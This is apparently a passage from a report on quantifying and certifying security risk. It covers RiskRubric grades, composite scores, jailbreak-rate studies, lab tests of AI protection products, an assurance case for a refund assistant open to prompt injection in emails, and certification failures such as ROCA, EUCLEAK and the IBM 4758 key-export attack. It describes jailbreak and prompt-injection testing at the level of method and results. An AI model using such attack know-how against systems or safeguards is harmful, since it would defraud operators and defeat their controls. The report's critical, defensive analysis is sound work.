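
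This argument holds only if the ranges are estimated honestly and readers see them. A return of 9.83 looks like a measurement, even when it rests on assumed losses and one attack of each kind per year. FAIR Institute's *The Risk of Mis-Quantifying Risk* quotes Jack Jones, who helped to develop the FAIR standards, warning that automated tools with inaccurate results can do more harm than good. Actual losses are also slow to reveal a bad model. Kovrr's *What a Cyber Risk Number Cannot Tell You* (2026), by a company that sells such models, notes that an organisation can stay below its expected loss for a decade and then exceed its one-in-a-hundred-year loss twice in 18 months.

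The Open Group considers a range precise enough if more precision would not change the decision. The wholesaler's range of 20 to 2,000 attempts is too wide because it includes the break-even point of 80. If better information narrowed the range to between 150 and 600, the net return would be between 0.9 and 6.5, and the wholesaler could buy the safeguard without knowing the exact number.

An organization can start by counting the attempts in its own logs. The logs will miss some, but if they already show more than 80 a year, the missed attempts would only strengthen the case for buying the safeguard, provided that the estimates of its effect and of the cost per successful attempt are right.

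## Combining measurements into grades or assurance arguments

A buyer comparing AI products may have severity scores, attack success rates and loss estimates for each one but still need one overall judgment. A formula can combine these measurements into a grade. An assurance case instead uses them as evidence in a written argument for a stated claim. Engineers developed this method for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants.

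### How RiskRubric grades a model

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, runs the RiskRubric rating system. According to *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), it covered more than 40 models when it launched in 2025. An automated engine sends each model over 1,000 prompts to test reliability and over 200 adversarial prompts, and collects public information such as licence terms. A formula turns the results into a score from 0 to 100 and a letter from A to F, with a separate rating for each of six "pillars". *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) gives the original weights and those for version 2.

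| Pillar | What RiskRubric examines | Original weight | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Published data sources, training disclosures, licence | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | How much answers vary when the test repeats | 20% | 16% |
| Security | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, hostile code | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | Leaks of training data, requests for personal data | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | Filters against harmful content | 15% | 16% |
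| Reputation | The model's history and improvement | 5% | – |
| Excessive agency | Whether the system stays within its scope | – | 16% |

Anyone can read the core ratings for free, and Sima promised that enterprise users would later get the full test data. The engine also keeps transcripts, which for direct prompt injection show where the model ignored its restrictions or revealed hidden instructions (Reavis, 2025, *RiskRubric*). An engineer can use a transcript to work out what to fix, but can't do that from a B for security alone.

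The original version rates only the model, so the retailer's assistant would get the same grade with or without its refund tool. The Cloud Security Alliance planned to launch version 2 in the third quarter of 2026. This version extends the ratings to agents and to MCP servers, which are programs that supply tools and data to models. Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk will run their own test engines under the alliance's rules. They must keep raw results for audit, disclose when they score their own or an affiliate's product, and get stable scores when they repeat a test.

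Each version 2 score will carry a confidence index based on how many engines contributed to it and, as Catteddu describes it, not on how closely they agree. Scores of 50, 70 and 90 from three engines would therefore earn as much confidence as three scores of 70. Engines that draw on the same public jailbreaks could also agree closely while missing the same weaknesses.

The companies that run the engines have commercial interests too. Tumeryk's chief executive co-authored the concept paper for version 2, and Tumeryk (2026) offers RiskRubric assessments to AI developers and vendors. Catteddu's list of disclosure rules covers a company's own products but doesn't mention its customers' products.

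Catteddu counts the first version as a success because it expressed AI risk as a score and buyers found the grades useful. Neither fact shows that models graded A suffer fewer successful attacks than models graded C, as predictive validity would require. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates risk from impact, likelihood and attack success rates, but an automated test can't observe how often attackers will try.

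### What an average can hide

Suppose product A scores 40 on security and 95 on each of the other five pillars, while product B scores 80 on all six. A's average is (40 + 5 × 95) ÷ 6, or about 86, so A ranks above B despite its poor security.

| Rule | Product A | Product B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 85.8 | 80 | A |
| RiskRubric's original weights | 81.3 | 80 | A |
| RiskRubric's version 2 weights | 84.0 | 80 | A |
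| Geometric mean | 82.2 | 80 | A |
| Lowest pillar | 40 | 80 | B |
| At least 70 on every pillar, then average | Fails | 80 | B |

If w is the weight on security, A's score is 95 − 55w, so B wins only when w exceeds 27%. The original RiskRubric weight of 25% was just below that threshold, and the version 2 weight is further below it. Under the version 2 weights, A would still win even with a security score of 21. The geometric mean, the sixth root of the product of the six scores, penalizes low scores more than an ordinary average does, but not enough to change the winner here.

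In RiskRubric's defence, the new pillar for excessive agency also concerns security. If A scored 40 on that pillar too, its version 2 score would fall to 75 and B would rank higher. But a model with a flaw confined to one pillar could still get a good overall score.

SecureIQLab (2026), a testing laboratory in Texas, evaluated 12 conventional cloud firewalls and found that they averaged 94.3% on compliance but 48.7% on stopping advanced evasion techniques. A buyer who saw only the average of those two figures, 71.5%, would not know that the firewalls missed, on average, more than half of the evasion attacks.

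Averaging suits qualities that compensate for each other, as when a buyer might accept slower answers for a lower price. But good documentation doesn't stop the retailer's assistant from paying a thief. Taking the lowest score makes sense when each pillar covers a separate way to attack the system and the attacker can pick the weakest. But transparency doesn't cover a way to attack, so this method would give an undeservedly low grade to a product with excellent defences and a vague licence.

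Measurement error also biases the lowest score downward. If a product's true score is 80 on all six pillars, and the measurements have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5, its lowest measured score will average about 74. With 12 pillars, all with a true score of 80, it will average about 72.

The same errors affect pass marks. A product whose true score is 75 on every pillar should clear a pass mark of 70. With the same measurement error, it has an 84% chance of passing each pillar but only a 35% chance of passing all six. Testers can reduce the problem by repeating tests when a score is close to the pass mark, or by setting pass marks only for the pillars that matter to the buyer.

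Another advantage of pass marks is that they require the weakest assumptions about the scores. Averaging assumes that ten points are worth the same on every pillar and at every point on the scale, and a lowest-score rule assumes that 40 on security is as bad as 40 on privacy. Pass marks require only that a higher score on a pillar is better and that someone can justify where each mark is set. For the retailer, the pass mark for security should depend on how much money the assistant can pay out.

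In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI proposed one such floor, a minimum standard made up of defences that some developers already run. The standard is therefore achievable, but those defences may not be enough to prevent serious harm. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not jailbroken.

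### Where the weights come from

Someone has to choose the weights in a composite score, and it is tempting to let the data do it. Zhang, Lyu and Li (2025), in *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe a monitoring system that calculates weights from entropy, the measure of spread used earlier to compare severity scores. They rescale each indicator to run from 0 to 1, turn its n observations into shares p that add up to 1, and calculate

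E = −(Σ p × ln p) ÷ ln n

Weight = (1 − E) ÷ the sum of (1 − E) over all indicators

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the rate of abnormal requests to the system gets a weight of 0.591 and the frequency of sensitive words gets 0.409. They argue that calculating weights from the data removes subjective bias. But the method gives more weight to indicators whose values are spread unevenly, which are not necessarily the important ones. Suppose the retailer tracks two indicators for four weeks. After rescaling, the number of emails written entirely in capitals is 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the number of false refunds is 0, 1, 1 and 1. The email count gets 83% of the weight and the false refunds get 17%. Weights that change with the data also make it hard to compare this month's score with last month's.

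Most of the scheme uses fixed weights. Its real-time risk level is √(T² + I²), where T is 0.6 times an attack's frequency plus 0.4 times its stealth, and I combines data leakage, bias and availability with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the result can reach 1.41, although the top band, Critical, ends at 1.00. A frequent, stealthy attack with T at 0.8 and no impact scores 0.8, which is rated Critical and triggers immediate blocking. The score therefore doesn't measure expected harm, though blocking may still be a sensible precaution.

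Zhang and colleagues offer detection results as validation, reporting that the system finds hidden attacks, such as instructions to play a role that ignores the rules, and handles new attacks about three times as fast as an earlier solution. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper puts the delay in detecting role-play attacks at under 50 milliseconds in one place and under 15 seconds in another. Fast detection also wouldn't show that the weights are right.

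OWASP's 2026 list of top risks gives expert votes a weight of 0.75 and incident data a weight of 0.25. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead the OWASP project, classified 6,639 recorded incidents into 20 categories and corrected the counts for classification errors. The incident ranking agreed only weakly with the experts' ranking. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.20, and its 90% interval included zero. If that figure compares which ten of the 20 categories each ranking puts on the list, it means the two lists share six categories, compared with five expected by chance.

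When two inputs disagree this much, the weights largely decide the result. If both were on the same scale, a risk that trailed another by 0.2 in the expert vote would need a lead of more than 0.6 in the incident data to overtake it. Lambros and Wilson intended the incident data to adjust the expert vote without overriding it. That caution has some justification, because three of their four sources are databases of software flaws, where a hijacked refund assistant would rarely appear. But neither the votes nor the incident counts can show that weighting the expert vote at 0.75 is better than weighting it at 0.5.

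### A vulnerability ranking of five models

*Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models* (Onitiju and Vakilinia, 2026) ranks five models by a single vulnerability rate. Onitiju and Vakilinia collected jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, X and other public sources, generated variants, and sent 2,000 prompts to each model. The rates ranged from 11.9% for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, to 29.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in between. The paper recommends Llama 2 for "maximum security".

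The paper validates its dataset mainly by reporting a kappa of 0.89 between its two authors, who independently sorted the prompts into types of attack. This shows that they agreed on the types, but not that they could tell whether an attack succeeded, and the paper doesn't describe who or what judged success. About 32% of Llama 2's replies counted neither as refusals nor as successful attacks, so the ranking depends heavily on how unclear replies were classified. An older model may also look secure because it fails to decode a disguised request or to give a useful answer.

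The breakdown by attack type rests on even weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 100% of the privilege escalation attacks, which try to override the system's instructions, and Llama 2 failed none. All five models' rates for this type are multiples of 25%, which suggests that there may have been only four such prompts. If so, the results are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and as high as 53% for Llama 2. Onitiju and Vakilinia nevertheless attribute the difference to fundamental differences in architecture and advise against using GPT-3.5 Turbo wherever privileges matter.

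They also built a filter and report that it detects 83% of attacks on average, weighting six attack types equally. Detection ranges from 94% for role-play to 68% for social engineering, such as false urgency. If an attacker learns which type works best, the filter would catch about two-thirds of their attempts. The filter wrongly blocked about 5% of 400 harmless prompts, but 12% of those about role-playing games.

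### Laboratory tests of AI protection products

Independent laboratories have started testing the products that companies place around a model to block attacks. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) follows the rules of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), which require laboratories to announce tests publicly, treat products equally, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest. The laboratory considered 18 products, including ones from Cloudflare, Google and Palo Alto Networks.

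The plan has 24 attack scenarios, of which eight concern the model's input, 13 its output, and three the documents it retrieves, including one with hidden instructions. Another eight scenarios test for false alarms on harmless material, such as security training that quotes an attack, an order number that resembles a password, and a very long contract. The false alarms on order numbers would matter to the retailer because its customers put order numbers in most emails.

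SecureIQLab tests each product with the vendor's recommended default settings, which reflects how many companies would use it but may understate what a well-tuned product can do. Each attack earns one of four scores:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked, not logged | 75% |
| Logged, not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

Logging deserves credit because a company can't investigate an attack it never hears about. However, averaging these scores can rank products oddly. A product that blocks every attack without logging any gets 75%, while one that logs every attack but lets 30% through gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 25, or 77.5%. The retailer would probably prefer the first product, since logging an attack doesn't recover the stolen money. The scale also covers only threats, so it doesn't show how many points a product loses for blocking genuine customers.

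SecureIQLab reports security and ease of operation separately, so a high score for ease of operation can't offset missed attacks. In its conventional firewall test, the products averaged 84.4% on operation and 66.7% on security, a difference that a single combined score would hide.

SecureIQLab (2026) pays for the AI test itself and promised results before the Black Hat security conference in the summer of 2026. As of early December, no results for the 18 products appear to be public. Vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing, so the laboratory has some financial interest in results that vendors like. A vendor may ask to withdraw on limited grounds, and if SecureIQLab grants the request after testing, the report lists the product as "Tested, not published".

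In a related test that does have results, SecureIQLab included prompt injection when it evaluated 12 cloud services that protect web applications. Prompt injection scores ranged from 35% to 100%, and nine of the 12 products got 100%. The test can therefore identify weak products but can't rank the nine that got full marks. It also provides little evidence of how well the products resist adaptive attackers. SecureIQLab left these scores out of the overall rating, so a buyer who looks only at that rating wouldn't see that one product scored 35%.

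NSS Labs (2026), another testing company, published its method in April. It covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, agents' use of tools and performance, with hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to prepare for the exact attacks. NSS Labs tests only the features that a vendor documents and doesn't plan to name a single winner. This is fair to specialised products, but a vendor that documents fewer features faces fewer tests, so buyers need to check what each result leaves out.

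Designers of composite scores also have to decide how to count refusals of legitimate requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a leaderboard that tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Any formula that combines the two results sets how many wrongly refused requests count as much as one harmful answer. A bank and a novelist would reasonably choose different numbers, which is a reason to publish the two results separately.

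### How an assurance case works

An assurance case starts with a claim about a particular system in particular conditions. Its authors break the claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a record of who has access. In the argument, they explain why the narrower claims together establish the main one. Reviewers then look for reasons, often called defeaters, that a claim could be false or the evidence might not support it. The authors answer each defeater with more evidence, change the system, or record the doubt as unresolved.

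An early proposal for language models came from Momcilovic and colleagues in October 2024. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* describes guardrails at several stages of a deployment, plus a layer for reassessing the risks as attacks change. The approach is meant to help developers show that a system resists attacks and complies with the EU's AI Act. The paper's two example cases illustrate the method but don't test whether people who use it make better decisions.

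*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) goes further towards estimating real-world harm. A hypothetical developer asks testers to get past a model's safeguards and estimates how much effort this takes. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how much that effort would deter misuse, and keeps updating the estimate after release. If somebody finds an easy jailbreak, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond. Testers can measure effort fairly directly, but the conclusion also depends on how many criminals would give up after a week of trying, which is much harder to find out.

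### An assurance case for the refund assistant

If the retailer keeps its $50 cap on refunds and uses the release program that checks for a warehouse return, it could claim that, over the next three months, emails from outsiders will cause the assistant to pay less than $5,000 in unauthorised refunds.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can pay only through the release program | A list of accounts that can move money; attempts to pay without the program | An old tool still has payment rights |
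| The program refuses refunds without a logged return | Code review; test requests for coats that nobody returned | Two requests for one return both get paid |
| Only warehouse staff can log a return, and they log it correctly | Access settings; spot checks of parcels | A thief returns an empty box and staff log it unopened |
| If one of these controls fails, someone will stop the refunds before losses reach $5,000 | A drill with planted false refunds | An attacker makes 100 requests overnight |

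If the first three claims are true, no unauthorised refund can go out. The fourth limits the damage if one of them is false. None of the four claims requires the model to resist prompt injection, so the retailer doesn't need an attack success rate for this argument. Without the release program, the retailer would need both that rate and an estimate of how many attacks to expect.

The counter-arguments lead to specific fixes. Staff can open parcels before logging them, and the program can mark a return as used once it has paid the refund. The program also needs an automatic stop to counter the overnight attack, for example when refunds exceed returned stock by $1,000. A warehouse manager who knows nothing about language models could have spotted the empty box problem, but would have had no way to raise it if shown only a grade of B.

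### Putting a probability on the main claim

Engineers have proposed several ways to calculate how confident managers should be in an assurance argument's main claim. Some use Bayesian networks, which give each claim a probability that depends on the claims below it. Others use Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor divide belief between a claim, its opposite and "don't know".

The simplest calculation multiplies probabilities. If the retailer is 95% sure of each of the first three claims, and they are independent, it should be 86% sure that all three are true. Suppose a careful engineer splits each claim into ten steps and assigns 95% to every step. The product of the 30 probabilities is 21%, although nothing about the system has changed. Each step would need a probability of 99.5% to keep the result at 86%, and few people can tell 95% from 99.5% when judging whether an access list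 is complete.

Averaging, by contrast, can overstate confidence. If the retailer is 95% sure of two claims and learns that the third is false, the average is still 63%, even though the argument fails without the third claim.

Dempster–Shafer theory can conclude that a system has no flaw even when two reviewers are each almost certain that it has one, a problem Lotfi Zadeh described in 1979. Suppose one reviewer is 99% sure that the refund system has a flaw in the release program and assigns 1% to there being no flaw. A second reviewer is 99% sure that the flaw is in the warehouse log and also assigns 1% to no flaw. If the three possibilities are treated as mutually exclusive, the theory's standard rule discards every combination in which the reviewers contradict each other. Only "no flaw" remains, so the rule assigns it 100%. Later versions of the rule handle conflict differently, but the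 user has to choose among them.

*An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2017) reviewed proposals of this kind and found that they could give implausible results in some cases. Proponents had usually presented an example in which the answer looked reasonable, instead of testing the technique in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. A sound method may still be possible, but "97% confidence" in an assurance case may have no more support than a letter grade.

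### What an argument exposes

Supporters of assurance cases can reply that the main benefit doesn't depend on a final number. A grade of 84 hides the choice of weights, the age of the attacks and the assumption that the buyer's system resembles the one tested. An argument must state such assumptions for its conclusion to follow, so a reader can dispute them one at a time. It also shows when its conclusion is no longer supported. If the retailer raises the refund cap to $500, the fourth claim clearly needs new evidence, but RiskRubric's grade for the model would stay the same.

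Writing an argument down doesn't guarantee that anyone will challenge it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers behind the accident, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. If the team that built the retailer's assistant also wrote its assurance case, they would be tempted to make the same assumption, so the retailer should pay somebody else to look for counter-arguments.

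A more practical objection to assurance cases is that each one takes skilled people's time and covers only one deployment. RiskRubric can refresh scores for 40 models every month because most of its process is automated. A retailer choosing among 40 models could set pass marks on the pillar scores to narrow the list to three, then write an assurance case for the one it plans to connect to its refund tool.

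Numbers can still support individual claims in that case, as long as somebody can check each claim. If the release program handles 3,000 randomly chosen test requests for unreturned coats without paying any, the retailer can put a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the program's failure rate for such requests. This bound supports the second claim in the table, but it isn't evidence about whether the warehouse opens its parcels.

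## How established security certification works and how well it has performed

The retailer could write an assurance case for its refund assistant, but an insurer or business partner might not believe it. Certification addresses this problem by having an outside assessor check the claims against a written standard. Governments have run such schemes for computer products since the 1980s, so there is a long record of what assessors find and miss.

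### What each scheme certifies

Common Criteria, an international standard also known as ISO/IEC 15408, covers products such as firewalls and smartcards. In 2024, the European Union adopted EUCC, its own scheme based on Common Criteria. FIPS 140-3 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. ISO/IEC 27001 covers an organisation's management system, the procedures it uses to find and handle its security risks. SOC 2 covers the controls of a service provider, such as a cloud company, and results in an auditor's report instead of a certificate.

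| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Result | What a customer still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, EUCC | One version of a product in one configuration | Certificate | Whether it runs that version and configuration |
| FIPS 140-3 | A cryptographic module | Certificate at level 1 to 4 | Whether the surrounding software uses the module safely |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages security risks | Certificate | Whether a particular product is secure |
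| SOC 2 | A service provider's controls | Auditor's report | Whether the controls address the customer's own risks |

If the company that hosts the retailer's assistant has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, it has a process for considering risks such as prompt injection, but that process could end with a decision to accept the risk. The retailer can learn more from a SOC 2 report, but only if somebody reads it, because an auditor can issue a report that lists serious failures.

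*No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish companies, found that some customers refuse to work with a supplier that lacks such documents. Several participants called the price of certification a major barrier. One company had completed an ISO 27001 project and passed a compliance check without getting a certificate, so a company can be compliant without being certified.

### From security target to certificate

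A Common Criteria evaluation starts with a security target, a document in which the vendor describes the product's security functions and, in most evaluations, the threats they counter. The security target also defines the target of evaluation, the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate will cover. Vendors often base the security target on a protection profile, a template of requirements for one type of product.

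Suppose a vendor sold the retailer's refund-release program as a product. In the security target, the vendor might list thieves who request refunds without returning anything as a threat, and claim that the program pays only when the warehouse log shows a return. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) quotes the standard's distinction between correct controls, which do what the vendor claims, and sufficient controls, which counter the threats if the controls are correct. A program that always checks the log is correct, but it is insufficient if a thief can get a return logged by sending back an empty box.

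An accredited laboratory then follows the vendor's setup guide to put the product in its evaluated configuration, tests the functions, looks for vulnerabilities and writes a technical report. A national certification body reviews the report, issues the certificate, and publishes the security target and a summary, but not the laboratory's full report. According to *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* (Patel, 2026), more than 30 countries recognise the certificates, and an evaluation usually takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

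Patel evaluated network and server products at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Many of the problems in the paper are mundane. For example, a security target lists twelve encryption options but the device offers nine, or an evaluator following the setup guide gets stuck and has to reset the device. Finding such errors before customers rely on the product is a benefit of certification.

A product can also pass when parts of it have been tested only lightly. Evaluators can easily test how a device accepts connections, because they control the computer at the other end. Some devices give them no convenient way to test the connections that the device itself starts, so they test those less. Evaluators also check requirements one at a time, which can miss flaws that appear only when two functions interact. Patel doesn't estimate how often any of this happens, and writes from one evaluator's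 experience under one national scheme.

### What assurance levels grade

Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Common Criteria (2022) describes them as a scale that balances the level of assurance against the cost and feasibility of obtaining it.

| Level | What the evaluator adds at this level | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Independent tests, user guidance, a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
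| EAL2 | Basic design, the developer's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Fuller test coverage, controls on the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design, part of the implementation (such as source code) | Enhanced-Basic |
| EAL5 | Design descriptions in a partly formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 and EAL7 | More formal design descriptions, deeper testing | High |

These levels grade how thoroughly somebody checked the vendor's claims. If one laboratory evaluates the refund program at EAL2 and another evaluates the same code at EAL4, the retailer has better grounds for trusting the program, but it is no more secure unless the vendor fixed something during the process. A product with one trivial security function can also get a higher level than a product with many strong ones.

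The levels give some indication of strength, because higher ones require resistance to more capable attackers, but only for the functions and threats in the security target.

The US scheme no longer uses EALs. It requires every product of a given type to meet the same protection profile exactly, so buyers can compare two firewalls more easily, but vendors can't earn credit for deeper checking. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how demanding the vulnerability analysis is.

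### How evaluators score an attacker's effort

Evaluators calculate an attack's "attack potential" to decide whether a Basic or a High attacker could carry it out. They add up points for five factors, using a table in Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
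| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Access | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy (under a day), 4 for moderate (under a month), 10 for difficult (a month or more) |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several custom-made kinds |

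A total of 0 to 9 is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Suppose an expert (6 points) needs a month (4), sensitive design information (7) and specialised equipment (4) to break a smartcard, and has unlimited access to cards (0). The total is 21, so the attack is rated High. If the attack works, a card being evaluated for resistance to High attackers fails, while one being evaluated only for resistance to Moderate attackers can still pass.

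One worked example in the methodology rates an attack that guesses a pass number. Users choose four to six digits, without repeating a digit or using a run such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so finding the number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman can do this with standard equipment and public information, and the methodology gives the attack a total of 1 point. The table gives 1 point for a search of more than a day, so this total implies unlimited access. The example describes access as easy, which should add at least another point. Either total is far below 10 points, so the mechanism would fail at every assurance level.

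Requiring six digits would give 151,190 possible numbers and an average search of about 52 days, worth 7 points. With unlimited access, the total would be 7, which is still Basic. If the attacker had to spend all that time at a terminal in a guarded office, access would add 10 points, for a total of 17, or Moderate. The rating therefore depends as much on the deployment as on the pass number. But the calculation counts the length of the search twice, under both time and access.

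Common Criteria acknowledges that the factors are not independent and that the values are "not mathematically proven". Adding the values treats ordinal ratings as if they were equally spaced, as AIVSS also does with its agent factors. Attack potential has a firmer basis in practice, because an evaluator can carry out the attack and see whether it works and how long it takes. But evaluators often estimate the effort of a full attack instead of carrying it out, and they have to record their reasons.

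A thief could exploit the retailer's refund flaw in less than a day with an email account and no inside knowledge. The attack potential score is therefore 0, or 3 if hiding text in an email requires a proficient person. The assistant would fail evaluation at any level, whether it can pay out $50 or $50,000, because attack potential doesn't measure harm or how many people will try the attack.

An attack's score can also fall after certification. If somebody publishes the smartcard's design, the 21-point attack loses 7 points. If somebody then releases a tool that replaces the expert, it loses 6 more and drops to Basic. According to slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026), the smartcard version of the table scores the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which makes it easier to recognise an attack that takes months to discover but only hours to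 copy.

### Flaws that evaluators missed

In 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in a library that Infineon chips used to generate RSA keys. It let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) linked ROCA directly to 16 Common Criteria certificates and found another 119 that refer to those, though not every product that refers to a vulnerable one is vulnerable.

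Such flaws spread easily among smartcards because vendors build the cards from several layers that already have certificates. *Chain of trust* (2024) attributes this practice to reuse and lower costs. This layering can also make a flaw hard to trace. In June 2017 an Austrian company warned EU governments about two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same library, and the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September, shortly before an election with online voting.

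In 2024, the security company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, a flaw in another function of Infineon's cryptographic library. Kondziela explains in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (2025) that an attacker can exploit a subtle leak to extract a secret key from a YubiKey 5, a secure login device, and clone the device. NinjaLab estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all of which tested for resistance to Moderate or High attackers. A reader quotes this estimate in the comments on Schneier's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024).

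The failure was less severe than the number 80 suggests, because evaluations of products that share a component can reuse earlier results, so these were not 80 independent searches. An attack rated at 25 points or more also wouldn't contradict any certificate, since the highest level covers attacks only up to 24. But a customer who bought a certified key probably expected more protection than that. Roche's *EUCLEAK* describes a test card certified at EAL5+ in 2018. Its library had the same version number as the one behind ROCA, so even the publicity about ROCA did not lead evaluators to the flaw reported in *EUCLEAK*.

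Other failures happened where a certified part met something else. The IBM 4758, a device that stored encryption keys for banks, had the highest FIPS 140 level and several layers of tamper detection. According to Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, the evaluation did not cover the software that controlled how bank staff could use the keys. This software refused to export a strong 112-bit key protected only by a weak 56-bit key. An attacker could get around the rule in four steps:

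1. Ask the device to generate two weak keys.
2. Find each one by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
3. Join them as the two halves of a 112-bit key, which the device accepted as strong.
4. Export the bank's keys under this new key, and decrypt them.

The physical protection was irrelevant to this attack. In a similar case, Minerva, a smartcard used a certified toolkit that offered a secure version and a fast version of the same calculation. The fast version lacked protection against attackers who measure the chip's timing or power use, and the card's developers probably chose it by mistake.

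### Vulnerabilities across 5,356 certificates

Janovsky and colleagues automatically matched 5,356 current and expired Common Criteria certificates against the US National Vulnerability Database. They found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, or 7%.

That figure is probably too low, because the researchers could match only 684 certificates to any product listed in the database. Of those, 53% had a known vulnerability. The 53% may be too high for certified products in general, since products often enter the database when somebody reports a flaw in them. When the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand, 89% were correct. The smartcard industry rarely reports flaws to the database, so the researchers excluded smartcards from the rest of the analysis.

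Of the vulnerabilities found, 59% became public after certification. The other 41% were already public, which is surprising because evaluators are supposed to search for known flaws. Some of the certified products may have included a fix, and some flaws may have been in parts outside the target of evaluation. The data can't distinguish these cases from careless evaluations.

The study also tested whether products with higher assurance levels had fewer or milder vulnerabilities. The rank correlation between EAL and the number of vulnerabilities was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between EAL and average CVSS score was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have milder flaws. The correlation between severity and the depth of the vulnerability analysis alone was −0.34.

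This is modest evidence that deeper checking helps. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationship with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Products submitted for certification at high levels may also differ from the rest in size, purpose and popularity with researchers. The study has no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification itself reduces vulnerabilities.

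### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme covers basic measures against common attacks, such as keeping software up to date and controlling access to accounts, and organisations renew their certificates every year. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and presented this as proof that the scheme works. An earlier official figure was 80%, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

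Selection could explain much of the difference. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1%. Those that volunteer are probably more careful than average. Suppose 1% of careful firms and 14% of careless ones make a claim each year. If all certified firms but only a tenth of uncertified ones are careful, certified firms will make claims 92% less often even if the certificate has no effect.

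A fourteenfold difference in risk is large, so selection may not explain all of it. Free insurance could also contribute, since many certificates include it and a firm that never shopped for a policy may be less likely to use it. Selection can also make the comparison understate the benefit of certification, because some firms get certified to win government contracts, and those contracts may make them more attractive targets.

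In a 2026 press release, the UK government wrote that certified organisations had made "92% fewer insurance claims". If this referred to the number of claims rather than the rate, it would not be evidence that certification works, because a group that makes up less than 1% of organisations would make about 99% fewer claims than everyone else even if certification had no effect.

Cyber Essentials probably prevents some incidents, because attackers often exploit outdated software and weak account controls. The 92% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many it prevents. The government could get a better estimate by offering free certification to randomly chosen firms and comparing their later losses with those of firms that did not get the offer.

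### A fixed target and a written threat model

Certification works best when the assessor can name exactly what the certificate covers, because otherwise nobody could repeat the tests or decide whether a later flaw contradicts the result. But a security patch changes the product, so the certificate doesn't cover the patched version. An operator then has to choose between that version and the certified one, which may have a publicly known flaw.

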